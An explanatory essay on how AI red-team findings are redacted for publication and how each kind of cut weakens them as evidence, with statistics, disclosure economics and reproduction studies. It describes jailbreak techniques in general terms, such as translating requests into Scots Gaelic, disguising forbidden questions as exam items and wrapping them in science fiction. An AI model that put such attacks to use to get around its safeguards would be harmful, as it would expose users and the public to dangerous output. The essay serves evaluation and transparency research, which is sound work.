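# How AI red-team findings are redacted for publication, and what redaction costs as evidence

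## What a red-team finding contains and why parts of it are withheld

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it or trying to make it misbehave in order to test it, with the owner's consent or for the owner's benefit. The testers may work for the developer or come from outside. Some write their attacks by hand, and others use a second AI model to generate thousands. Their results go first to the people who can fix the problem. Some results are later published, often in a system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards), but the public rarely sees everything the testers wrote down. Sanitizing means preparing results for a wider audience by removing, blurring, delaying or replacing parts of them.

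The term "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems. The practice is now mature in computer security, but the term has a looser meaning for AI. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". At a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but also that there were no settled best practices for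 it. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI developers have narrowed red teaming to finding faults in finished models, when it used to mean questioning a whole plan. A reader therefore learns very little from a company's statement that it "red-teamed" its model, and needs the individual findings for the detail.

### The fields of a finding

A finding is a single reported result that covers what the testers tried, on what system, how often, what happened, and what they think it shows. The right-hand column below describes an invented finding about a travel company's booking assistant.

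| Field | What it records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | The exact system under attack and the protections active at the time | The 3 March build, with its refund filter on |
| Tester's access and skill | What the testers could reach and how good they were | Two contractors with ordinary customer accounts and some experience of attacking chatbots |
| Method | The attack, the tools, and the instructions the testers worked from | Conversations of up to ten turns in which the tester poses as a manager |
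| Number of attempts | The denominator against which to count successes | 200 conversations, 14 of them successful |
| Raw outputs | What the system produced | 200 transcripts |
| Grading rule | What counts as success, and who decides | Success if the assistant promises a forbidden refund; two people read every transcript |
| Severity | How much harm the flaw could do | Medium: the company loses money but can reverse the payment |
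| Fix | What the developer changed, and how a retest went | The assistant checks each refund against the booking; no success in 200 new conversations |
| Conclusion | What the result is supposed to show | Ordinary customers can talk the assistant into refunds it should refuse |

The attack success rate here is 14 in 200, or 7 percent. That number means little without the other rows.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of access, from an early snapshot with no safety measures to the released product with its account monitoring. Tests on the snapshot tell a developer about the model's underlying abilities, but only tests on the released product include all the protections a real user would meet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting checklist for tests of chemical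 and biological abilities, therefore asks developers to state both the exact version and the active safeguards. It warns that reporting only tests with the safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak (an input that gets past the safety measures).

The instructions given to red-teamers are also part of the method. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. They then simulated 22,500 attacks, using an AI model as the attacker and changing only the instructions. Examples in the instructions were associated with higher success rates, and explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Success rates were also higher with very broad or very specific descriptions of the risk than with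 descriptions in between. The researchers conclude that nobody can interpret results without the instructions behind them. That seems too strong for a single documented failure, which readers can interpret from its transcript, but about right for a success rate.

The denominator of a failure rate can also be hard to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's report that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. That is a rate per prompt, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures. Attempts also differ in kind. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert, each adapted to the last reply, as one attempt.

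Raw outputs matter because they let someone else reapply the grading rule or use a different one. If the booking assistant's graders had counted only refunds it actually paid out, the 14 might have shrunk to 3. The platform described in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) keeps a severity label for each finding, along with a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, the successful prompt and the reply, the attack strategy, and a link to the whole conversation.

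Severity is the least reliable field. A model that explains something dangerous adds little danger if any motivated person could find the same explanation with a search engine, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely include that comparison. For the conclusion, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would count as strong evidence that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those thresholds before running the test.

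### How far a finding should change a reader's mind

The evidential value of a finding is how far it should change a reasonable reader's belief about the system. Bayes' rule puts this in a form simple enough for a pocket calculator:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a given result if the system is unsafe, divided by the chance of seeing it if the system is acceptable. If the ratio is 1, the result should not change the reader's estimate of whether the system is unsafe.

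Suppose a model gives a harmful answer either to 1 prompt in 1,000, which its developer considers too many, or to 1 in 2,000, which the developer could accept. A reader thinks the two rates equally likely. Testers then send 520 independent prompts and get no harmful answers. The chance of that result is about 59 percent for the worse model and 77 percent for the better one. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which lowers the reader's probability that the model is the worse one from 50 percent to about 44. If exactly one answer had been harmful, the ratio would have been 1.54 and the probability would have risen to about 61 percent. Both ratios are Kaur's, and neither result changes the reader's estimate much.

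The size of the ratio depends on how differently good and bad systems perform on the test, which an attack success rate alone does not show. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and against an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If that campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If the campaign instead succeeds against acceptable models 85 percent of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third, even though the attack is just as powerful. A developer can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

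Readers will rarely have actual numbers to put into the formula, but they can still use it to decide which missing fields to worry about, namely those that would change either of the two chances.

### One failure against a clean sheet

A single example can show that a flaw exists. If one transcript of the booking assistant promising a forbidden refund is genuine, then customers can get such a promise, however many other attempts failed. The reader needs to know that the transcript is real and that the graders read it correctly. (How often the flaw turns up is a separate matter, and one transcript does not settle it.)

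A claim that no serious flaw was found differs from a claim that one was, because people who barely looked could truthfully say they found nothing. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that bugs often escape detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources.

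The number of prompts a red team needs depends on how rare the failure is. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100, 299 independent prompts bring the chance of finding no failures below 5 percent. Kaur calculates that a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 prompts. Finding no failures is therefore decent evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones, which in some categories are the catastrophic ones. Zero failures in 520 prompts supports 95 percent confidence that the rate on prompts like those is below about 1 in 174.

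Even that limit holds only if the prompts are independent, and test sets often contain groups of near-copies. If each group has ten prompts and the correlation between their results is only 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the testers tried. A different team, or the same team with more rounds or better tools, might have tried other kinds.

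A clean result therefore depends on more of the fields than a failure does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, reports that some experts think a claim of inability (the model cannot do this) calls for more openness than other results. Their reasons are that outsiders need the detail to review the claim, and that details of a test that found no dangerous ability should reveal less dangerous information.

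### Repeating a test and confirming a result

A finding is reproducible if someone else can repeat the test from the report and get a compatible result. It is independently verified if someone who does not answer to the party making the claim confirms it, whether or not the public can repeat the test. A reproducible finding can still lack independent verification.

Outside reviewers can check material that is withheld from the public, as they have with Anthropic's risk reports, which are broader than a single finding. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns another Anthropic report, METR used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more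 than two dozen questions. The public can't repeat these reviews, so readers get only an outsider's judgment. Its worth depends on what the outsider did, since reading an unredacted argument is a weaker check than rerunning the tests behind it.

Conversely, if a developer publishes every prompt, the code and the grading rule for an attack on a model that anyone can download, anyone can repeat the test, but the finding has no independent confirmation until someone unconnected with the developer does so. If the grading rule is faulty, repeating the test with the same rule will produce the same wrong number.

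Even a developer who wants to make a finding fully reproducible may be unable to. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the test may have used a private version of the model, private software around it, or private questions.

### Two reasons for withholding

A confidentiality redaction protects trade secrets, personal data, clients or security arrangements. The contractors who tested the booking assistant would name in their report the travel company, the supplier of its refund filter and any real customers whose details appeared in the transcripts. They would remove those names before publishing.

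A hazard redaction removes a detail because it could help someone cause harm. Here that would be the exact sentence the tester used to pass as a manager, while it still works on the assistant. Ahmad and colleagues write that exposing a little-known technique can speed up misuse. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish a sample test question but black out a detail such as the name of the virus. It also worries about what it calls attention hazards, where a report does harm just by drawing attention to a way of misusing AI.

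Sometimes both reasons apply to the same material. A private set of questions about dangerous biology is an asset that a company paid for, and it may also be a hazard in the wrong hands. Which reason a developer relies on still matters, because a hazard can lapse, while a trade secret has no set end date. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that details of a vulnerability may be shared more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

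Neither reason justifies withholding a result that is merely embarrassing, but an outsider cannot tell from a gap in the text why something was removed. McCaslin and colleagues warn the AI industry with the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

### Who sees which version

The developer's own staff see the most, since they have to fix the flaw. Contracted evaluators come next. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions before release. Governments receive some material that the public does not. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. The fourth audience is vetted researchers, whom a developer trusts with sensitive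 methods, and the last is the public.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information about biological tests into three tiers. The public gets the research question, the general method, sample tasks, headline results and limitations. Trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, also get the detailed methods and the full account of who might misuse the model and how. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay with the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, national security agencies. Some items move between tiers depending on the result. For example, the name of the tested model is normally public unless the test exposed a weakness that someone could exploit to do serious harm.

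Companies drew up this scheme for their own results, and it covers only biology. The audiences also don't form a strict hierarchy. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a March 2025 agreement under which member firms, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, tell one another about jailbreaks and other weaknesses, so a competitor may learn of a flaw before any outside researcher does.

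## What each kind of cut removes from the evidence

The public usually reads a finding after somebody has cut it, and how much evidence survives depends on the kind of cut. In an invented example, three contractors with ordinary paid accounts spend 60 hours on a chatbot and develop an attack that disguises a forbidden question as part of a school exam. They write 40 forbidden questions, ten each about fraud, hacking, poisons and explosives. A script sends each disguised question ten times, because the same message can fail nine times and work on the tenth. An AI judge counts a reply as a success if it contains at least one usable step. The attack succeeds at least once on 12 of the 40 questions, with 15 successes in 400 tries.

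The attack success rate can be reported as 30 percent, the share of questions an attacker can get answers to with ten tries at each (12 of 40), or as 3.75 percent, the chance that a single try works (15 of 400). The lower figure matters more if the company suspends accounts after one suspicious message. According to government guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), evaluators should make clear which situation their numbers describe, since a single trial differs from a user asking the same thing in hundreds of ways. A reader who sees only the 3.75 percent figure cannot work out the 30 percent figure from it.

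### Six cuts to one finding

| Cut | What the public reads | What the cut protects |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | A black bar over the exam disguise | Other users, while the disguise still works |
| Generalizing | "A role-play attack on a consumer chatbot" | The exact wording and the product's reputation |
| Aggregating | The two totals, with no counts by subject or question | The location of the chatbot's weakest spots |
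| Replacing the task | A test on a secret biscuit recipe instead of poisons | Everyone who would have to handle questions about poisons |
| Paraphrasing outputs | "The chatbot gave partial instructions" | The instructions themselves |
| Dropping identities | "External testers" | The contractors' privacy and the company's list of suppliers |

Once the company deletes the wording that disguises a harmful request, outsiders who try to reproduce the result have to guess the most important part of the attack. They also can't judge whether the attack took ingenuity or whether an amateur could have found it in an afternoon. The company could instead delay publishing the wording until it has a fix. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight downloadable models for the engineering consortium MLCommons in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They withhold the exact prompts, reusable templates,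 procedures and code, but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

Deleting whole rows also changes the numbers. If the company drops the ten poison questions as too sensitive to mention, and one of them had leaked, the result becomes 11 of 30 questions, or 37 percent. The rate rises even though the most worrying leak is gone from the record. Readers can allow for an exclusion only if they know about it. Maple and colleagues disclose that they implemented twelve attacks but report figures for eleven, because of a limitation in their automated grading.

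Defenders can still learn roughly where to look from a generalized finding. But an engineer at another company can't tell from "a role-play attack" whether an existing filter would stop it, and a customer can't tell from "a consumer chatbot" whether the finding concerns the product on their phone. Readers can also interpret a class name too broadly. Role-play and template attacks were among the most effective that Maple and colleagues tried, but they tested representative attacks from each category rather than every variant.

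Aggregating does subtler damage by hiding how often each question leaked. Suppose eight fraud questions and three hacking questions leaked once each, while one poison question leaked four times in ten tries. A reader who sees only the totals would not know that the most dangerous leak was also the easiest to reproduce. Nor could the reader work out what a more patient attacker would achieve, because the totals fit two very different cases. If every question had the same 3.75 percent chance of leaking on each try, ten tries at each would make about 13 of the 40 leak on average, close to the 12 in the example, and a hundred tries at each would make about 39 leak. If the other 28 questions are immune, no number of tries will make more than 12 leak.

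The average in the MLCommons results describes almost none of the models tested. Attacks raised the average share of unsafe replies from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, a rise of 7.57 points. For the three smaller models, which have 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) or fewer, the average rise was about 21 points. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. If the overall average weights the eight models equally, the average change for the five larger ones must have been about zero. Maple and colleagues publish this breakdown and warn that eight models are too few to settle whether size is the reason.

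Replacing a dangerous task with a harmless stand-in changes the test. The contractors might tell the chatbot to guard a secret biscuit recipe, then see whether the exam disguise gets the chatbot to reveal it. The company could publish every transcript, but readers would no longer know whether the chatbot gives out dangerous information about poisons. Its developer may have trained it much harder to guard that information than to guard recipes, so the stand-in would make it look less safe than it is. Or the disguise may work better for poisons, because they are a more believable exam topic than biscuits. In the MLCommons tests, the effect of attacks varied by subject and was largest for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, so a result on one subject is weak evidence about another. Testers can measure the difference by running both versions in private and publishing how closely the success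 rates agree.

An invented example removes much less evidence when it only illustrates the test and the counts still come from the real questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests such synthetic examples for datasets about weapons or cyberattacks, along with an account of how the evaluators built and validated the real examples.

When a paraphrase replaces the outputs, the reader can't check whether the 15 successful replies contained anything usable. The judge may have counted confident nonsense as a success. Maple and colleagues found that their AI judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe, and even a small error rate of this kind matters when successes are rare. A judge that wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe replies would produce about eight false successes in 400 tries, more than half of the 15. A company that can't print the replies can still publish how many of them a person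 checked and how often that person disagreed with the judge.

If a report omits the testers' identities, readers can't tell how skilled the testers were or who paid them, and may mistake two reports by one team for independent confirmation. A description such as "three contractors paid by the developer, each with two years' experience of attacking chatbots" usually works as well as a name. It is harder to substitute a description for the tested model's name and version. Without them, outsiders can't retest the model, and users can't tell whether the finding affects them.

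### When testers report no successful attack

Suppose the company fixes the chatbot, hires testers again and reports "no successful attack". The limits given earlier for clean results come from a short formula. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

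p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an attack fails in all 300 tries, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 1 percent, compared with about 9.5 percent after only 30 failed tries. If the company deletes the number of tries, a reader can't judge how strong the evidence is that the attack rarely works.

The limit also depends on whether we count tries or questions. In the original test, the chatbot never answered a question about explosives in 100 tries, which gives an upper limit of about 3 percent per try. But those tries covered only ten questions, so the same attack, with ten tries at each question, could still get answers to as many as 26 percent of all such questions.

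It is fair to assume that tries are independent when a script sends unrelated questions, but not when human testers read each reply and adapt the next message to it. Thirty variations on one bad idea tend to fail together, and colleagues who swap tips may all explore the same few ideas. Suppose 300 failed tries come from ten people with 30 tries each, and the correlation between any one person's results is 0.1. The standard correction for clusters, which earlier reduced 520 near-copied prompts to 274, makes the 300 tries worth about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 percent to nearly 4. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 19, and the limit is 14 percent.

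Learning can also make the evidence stronger than the formula suggests. A strong team that adapts after each failed attempt may search far more thoroughly than a script sending 300 unconnected messages, so the team's failure is more reassuring, though nobody can calculate by how much. To judge human testing, readers therefore need more than a message count. They also need to know how many people took part, for how long, and how many different approaches they tried.

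### Fields that usually carry little hazard

The number of attempts, the hours spent, the type of access and the grading rule are among the most useful details for weighing a finding, and a developer can usually publish all four. An attacker learns very little from "15 of 400 tries, 60 hours, ordinary accounts, success means at least one usable step". Maple and colleagues do something similar. They withhold their attacks but publish the number of base questions (264, or 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm) and name the published standard they used for grading, which covers whether a reply legitimizes harm and whether it enables harm.

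Each of the four fields has exceptions, though:

- **Denominators.** A count for each question would tell attackers that one poison question leaks four times in ten and is worth retrying. The totals don't give this away.
- **Hours.** "The first success took four minutes" advertises an easy target.
- **Access.** If the attack works only on accounts that can edit the chatbot's earlier replies, a precise description of the access gives away half the method.
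- **Grading rule.** A rule for poisons might list the steps that a correct answer must contain, and such a list is most of a recipe.

In most of these cases the company can publish a less specific version, such as "a paid account with some developer features" or "at least one step that an expert considers usable". The exceptions are a reason to make these fields vaguer occasionally, but not to omit them routinely.

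The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to explain how they calculated their scores, including the instructions to human graders or the prompt for an AI judge. But in public reports on misuse and jailbreaks, it wants them to withhold any feature of the metrics, protocol or test sets that could help an attacker. Evaluators can do both if they go through the grading rule part by part and remove only the dangerous parts.

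The Canadian AI Safety Institute published this guidance in July 2026, in a series by an international network of government evaluators. Its default is to maximize transparency, with disclosure in proportion to the risks of the system. At minimum, evaluators should share:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform
- the method, meaning what they measured and how
- the model or system, with its settings
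- caveats and limitations, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

Readers who see a percentage without the number of questions behind it can't calculate how uncertain it is. In the Institute's example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95 percent confidence interval for similar questions runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that scores 87 percent may not be better. The same kind of calculation for the invented finding's 12 leaks in 40 questions, a rate of 30 percent, gives a range from 18 to 45 percent.

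The guidance also names three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold. Two are hazard redactions, covering datasets with dangerous content and attack insights that would help malicious actors. The third is test questions, which evaluators withhold to keep the test valid, since later models could be trained on them and score well because they had seen the test. The Institute thinks evaluators may have to hold back a large share of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. Like the Frontier Model Forum, the Institute would let trusted bodies and developers see more than the public.

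The guidance is sensible, but it does not ask evaluators to list what they withheld. Without such a list, readers can't tell whether evaluators withheld a test's result or never ran the test.

### What a withheld result suggests

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, in which sellers know more than buyers about a product. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may say as little as they like, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the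 label, the seller does best to disclose everything.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. The argument depends on the strong assumption, which Milgrom points out, that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. In a variant where the buyer has time for only a few pieces of data, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. Someone reading a short selection of highlights from a long test campaign can reasonably make the same assumption.

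Readers of AI reports often don't know which tests took place, so the reasoning about apples doesn't apply. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives one reason managers keep quiet even when the information would not hurt their firm's future earnings: outsiders don't know whether the managers have any information at all. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) gives the formula. Suppose sellers learn something about their product half the time and hide the worse half of what they learn. Then 75 of every 100 sellers say nothing, and the 25 with bad news can hide among the 50 who have nothing to report.

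Disclosure can also hurt whoever makes it. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting theorist, showed in 1983 that when disclosure costs sellers money, they withhold middling news as well as bad news, because the benefit of publishing it is smaller than the cost. In AI the harm may come from competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory whose warning about a dangerous capability also lets a rival infer something about how far its research has got, which may lead the rival to invest sooner. A laboratory could therefore stay silent for reasons unrelated to weak safeguards. Ding also finds that if the laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident even though they sometimes lead the rival to invest sooner.

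The invented company offers a simple version of the problem. Suppose that 30 percent of its test results are bad, and that a share h of all results, good and bad alike, is truly unpublishable because of hazards or confidentiality. The company withholds those and also every bad result. Readers know that a result is missing but not why. The withheld results then consist of all the bad ones (0.3) and the unpublishable good ones (0.7h), so the chance that a withheld result is bad is

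0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7h)

Let h be the share of results that a company has to withhold whatever they show. As h rises, the chance that a withheld result is bad falls. It is 100 percent at h = 0 and 68 percent at h = 0.2. At h = 0.9 it is 32 percent, barely above the 30 percent for results in general, because the company has to withhold nearly everything anyway.

Developers probably withhold some bad results, though it would be extreme to assume they withhold all of them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on how developers document their models, acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. A comparison from psychology, cited in tairc's blog post *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, suggests how strong selection can be. In it, 96 percent of conventional papers supported their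 hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of papers that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results. Academic journals and AI companies have different motives, so the size of that gap can't be used to estimate how selectively AI companies publish.

A high share of bad results among the withheld ones does not prove bad faith, however, because a successful attack is more likely to be dangerous to publish than a failed one. If half of the bad results and a tenth of the good ones are too dangerous to publish, an honest company withholds 22 results out of every 100, 15 bad and 7 good. That makes 68 percent of its withheld results bad, the same share as for the selective company at h = 0.2. But the selective company withholds 44 results out of every 100, twice as many. The number of withheld results is another figure that is of almost no use to attackers, and publishing it would help a reader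 tell the two companies apart.

An outside reviewer can do better by examining the reason for each removal. At h = 0.2, every 100 results of the selective company include 24 bad results that are publishable, and 6 bad and 14 good results that are truly unpublishable. With no check, the company withholds all 44. If the reviewer catches half of the unjustified removals and gets those results published, 12 of the 24 stay hidden and the chance that a withheld result is bad falls to 18 in 32, or 56 percent. If the reviewer catches all of them, that chance falls to 6 in 20, or 30 percent, the same as for results in general.

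| Truly unpublishable share (h) | No check | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Nothing withheld |
| 0.2 | 68% | 56% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 31% | 30% |

Each percentage is the chance that a withheld result is bad. At h = 0, the partial check does not change that chance, but it halves the number of bad results that stay hidden. At h = 0.9, the check makes little difference because few removals are unjustified.

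The reviewer needs the power to get a result published, or at least to tell readers that a removal was unjustified. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms of this kind for evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access. The company would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information from the evaluators' reports. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. They would also state whether any redaction is material, meaning that the removed content bears on whether the report's conclusion is right. Companies already redact outside evaluators' reports, on varying terms.

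Punishing companies for unjustified silence may be less effective than it sounds. Dye's later paper models a sale in which the seller must pay the buyer damages if an investigator later discovers that the seller withheld information. Over a wide range of conditions, higher damages lead sellers to disclose less. Silence becomes more profitable because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller has said nothing. People who read about AI tests receive no damages, so the result may not apply directly.

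Companies sometimes reveal that they have been withholding information. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considers investors who learn bad news on their own. If the managers then release information that makes the news look less bad than feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it. The invented company could likewise reveal that it already knew about the attack if a stranger posted the exam disguise online and the company replied the next day that its own tests had found a success rate of only 3.75 percent.

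## What happens when outsiders try to reproduce published results

In October 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that they could get GPT-4 to answer forbidden requests 43 percent of the time by translating them into Scots Gaelic. As an example, they gave a reply, translated back into English, that seemed to explain how to build a bomb. They printed only its opening, which broke off during the first step.

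In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on two versions of GPT-4, using the same request and translation service, and printed three replies in full. All three began much like the original. The steps that followed were to plan the device, gather some materials, put them together and test the result. None of the replies contained anything useful about explosives.

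If the original paper had included the whole reply, readers could probably have spotted the problem at once. Finding it took about four months, and Souly and colleagues could repeat the attack only because the request, the language and the model were all public. If Yong and colleagues shortened the reply as a precaution, the cut may have removed nothing dangerous and only hidden how weak their example was. However, GPT-4's answers vary even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, so the missing part of the original may have been better than the three new replies. Three replies to one request are also too few to show what the 43 percent figure should have been.

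### How grading produced the gap

Many early studies counted any reply that did not refuse as a success. Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether a reply would help an attacker, so their grader, an AI model with written instructions, also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

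where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An obliging but empty reply therefore scores about as low as a refusal.

To check the grader, Souly and colleagues had five paid labellers rate 1,361 replies from four models, covering 17 attacks and 60 questions. They then compared several automated graders with the median human rating.

| Grader | Average error on a scale from 0 to 1 | Agreement with people on the ranking of attacks |
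|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The search for refusal phrases overrated the attacks by almost half the scale and tended to rank them in reverse. HarmBench, which a different team built, did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, so the result does not depend on Souly and colleagues' confidence in their own grader.

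Attacks that overcome a model's refusals also tend to make it less competent. Souly and colleagues tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, which answers forbidden questions without any attack. The attacks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A study that counts only refusals will therefore overrate attacks that leave the model too impaired to give very useful answers.

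The models are still unsafe, since an attacker who picked the best attack for each question would have scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three mainstream models tested.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight attacks on three small downloadable models, with 50 requests for each, and the graders' results differed just as widely. Translation into rarely used languages succeeded on 96.0 percent of requests according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7 percent according to a trained classifier, and 2.7 percent according to a grader that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

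The StrongREJECT instructions were sometimes more lenient than the classifier. An attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction scored zero with the classifier and 37.3 percent with the StrongREJECT instructions. Nguyen and colleagues point out that without independent labels for each reply, nobody can tell which grader made the mistakes. Readers with access to the replies could at least judge for themselves.

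### Comparing success rates from different papers

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and both measure them accurately. Its main example is a paper that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for an older attack. The new attack had 392 replies to choose from for each question, while the old one had a single reply. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

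Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 unaltered questions to a smaller Llama 2 model without using any attack. They asked each question 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random, and got at least one success on 83 percent of the questions. The study that supplied the questions had compared 17 attacks, with about 50 tries each, and the best had reached 88 percent on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, but much of that attack's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

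The questions also had problems. One supposedly harmful question asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten questions about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, might break them in seven and would not in two. They could check this because the earlier team had published its questions. If a developer withholds its questions as hazardous, a mistake like this could go unnoticed for years.

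Errors by the judge can also make equally safe models look different. The expected success rate is

(share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two models both give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless ones, so the measured harmful rate is 60 percent. For the second, it catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent, so the measured rate is 46 percent. Readers could correct for this if they had the judge's error rates for each model, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report them.

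Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Later researchers often can't correct a comparison of these rates unless someone kept very detailed logs. Chouldechova's team had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not good enough.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of replies allowed to two attacks could reverse their ranking. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat the science-fiction attack by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 replies and the science-fiction attack could use only one. When both could use five, the rewording attack lost by 50 percentage points. The researchers had also changed how the rewording attack searched, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

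In another test, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. Judged by the StrongREJECT instructions, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, though it had given none to the plain requests in the main benchmark. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. But repeated tries also give the judge more chances to err. A judge that examined all 100 replies to each request and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of harmless ones, independently each time, would report at least one harmful answer for about half the requests even if the model never gave any. The researchers also do not specify some details of how they selected replies, so an outsider could not repeat their comparison exactly either.

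### Missing instructions

Testers' instructions are often missing from published results. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 works, 38 on manual red teaming and 190 on automated methods. Some print the full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

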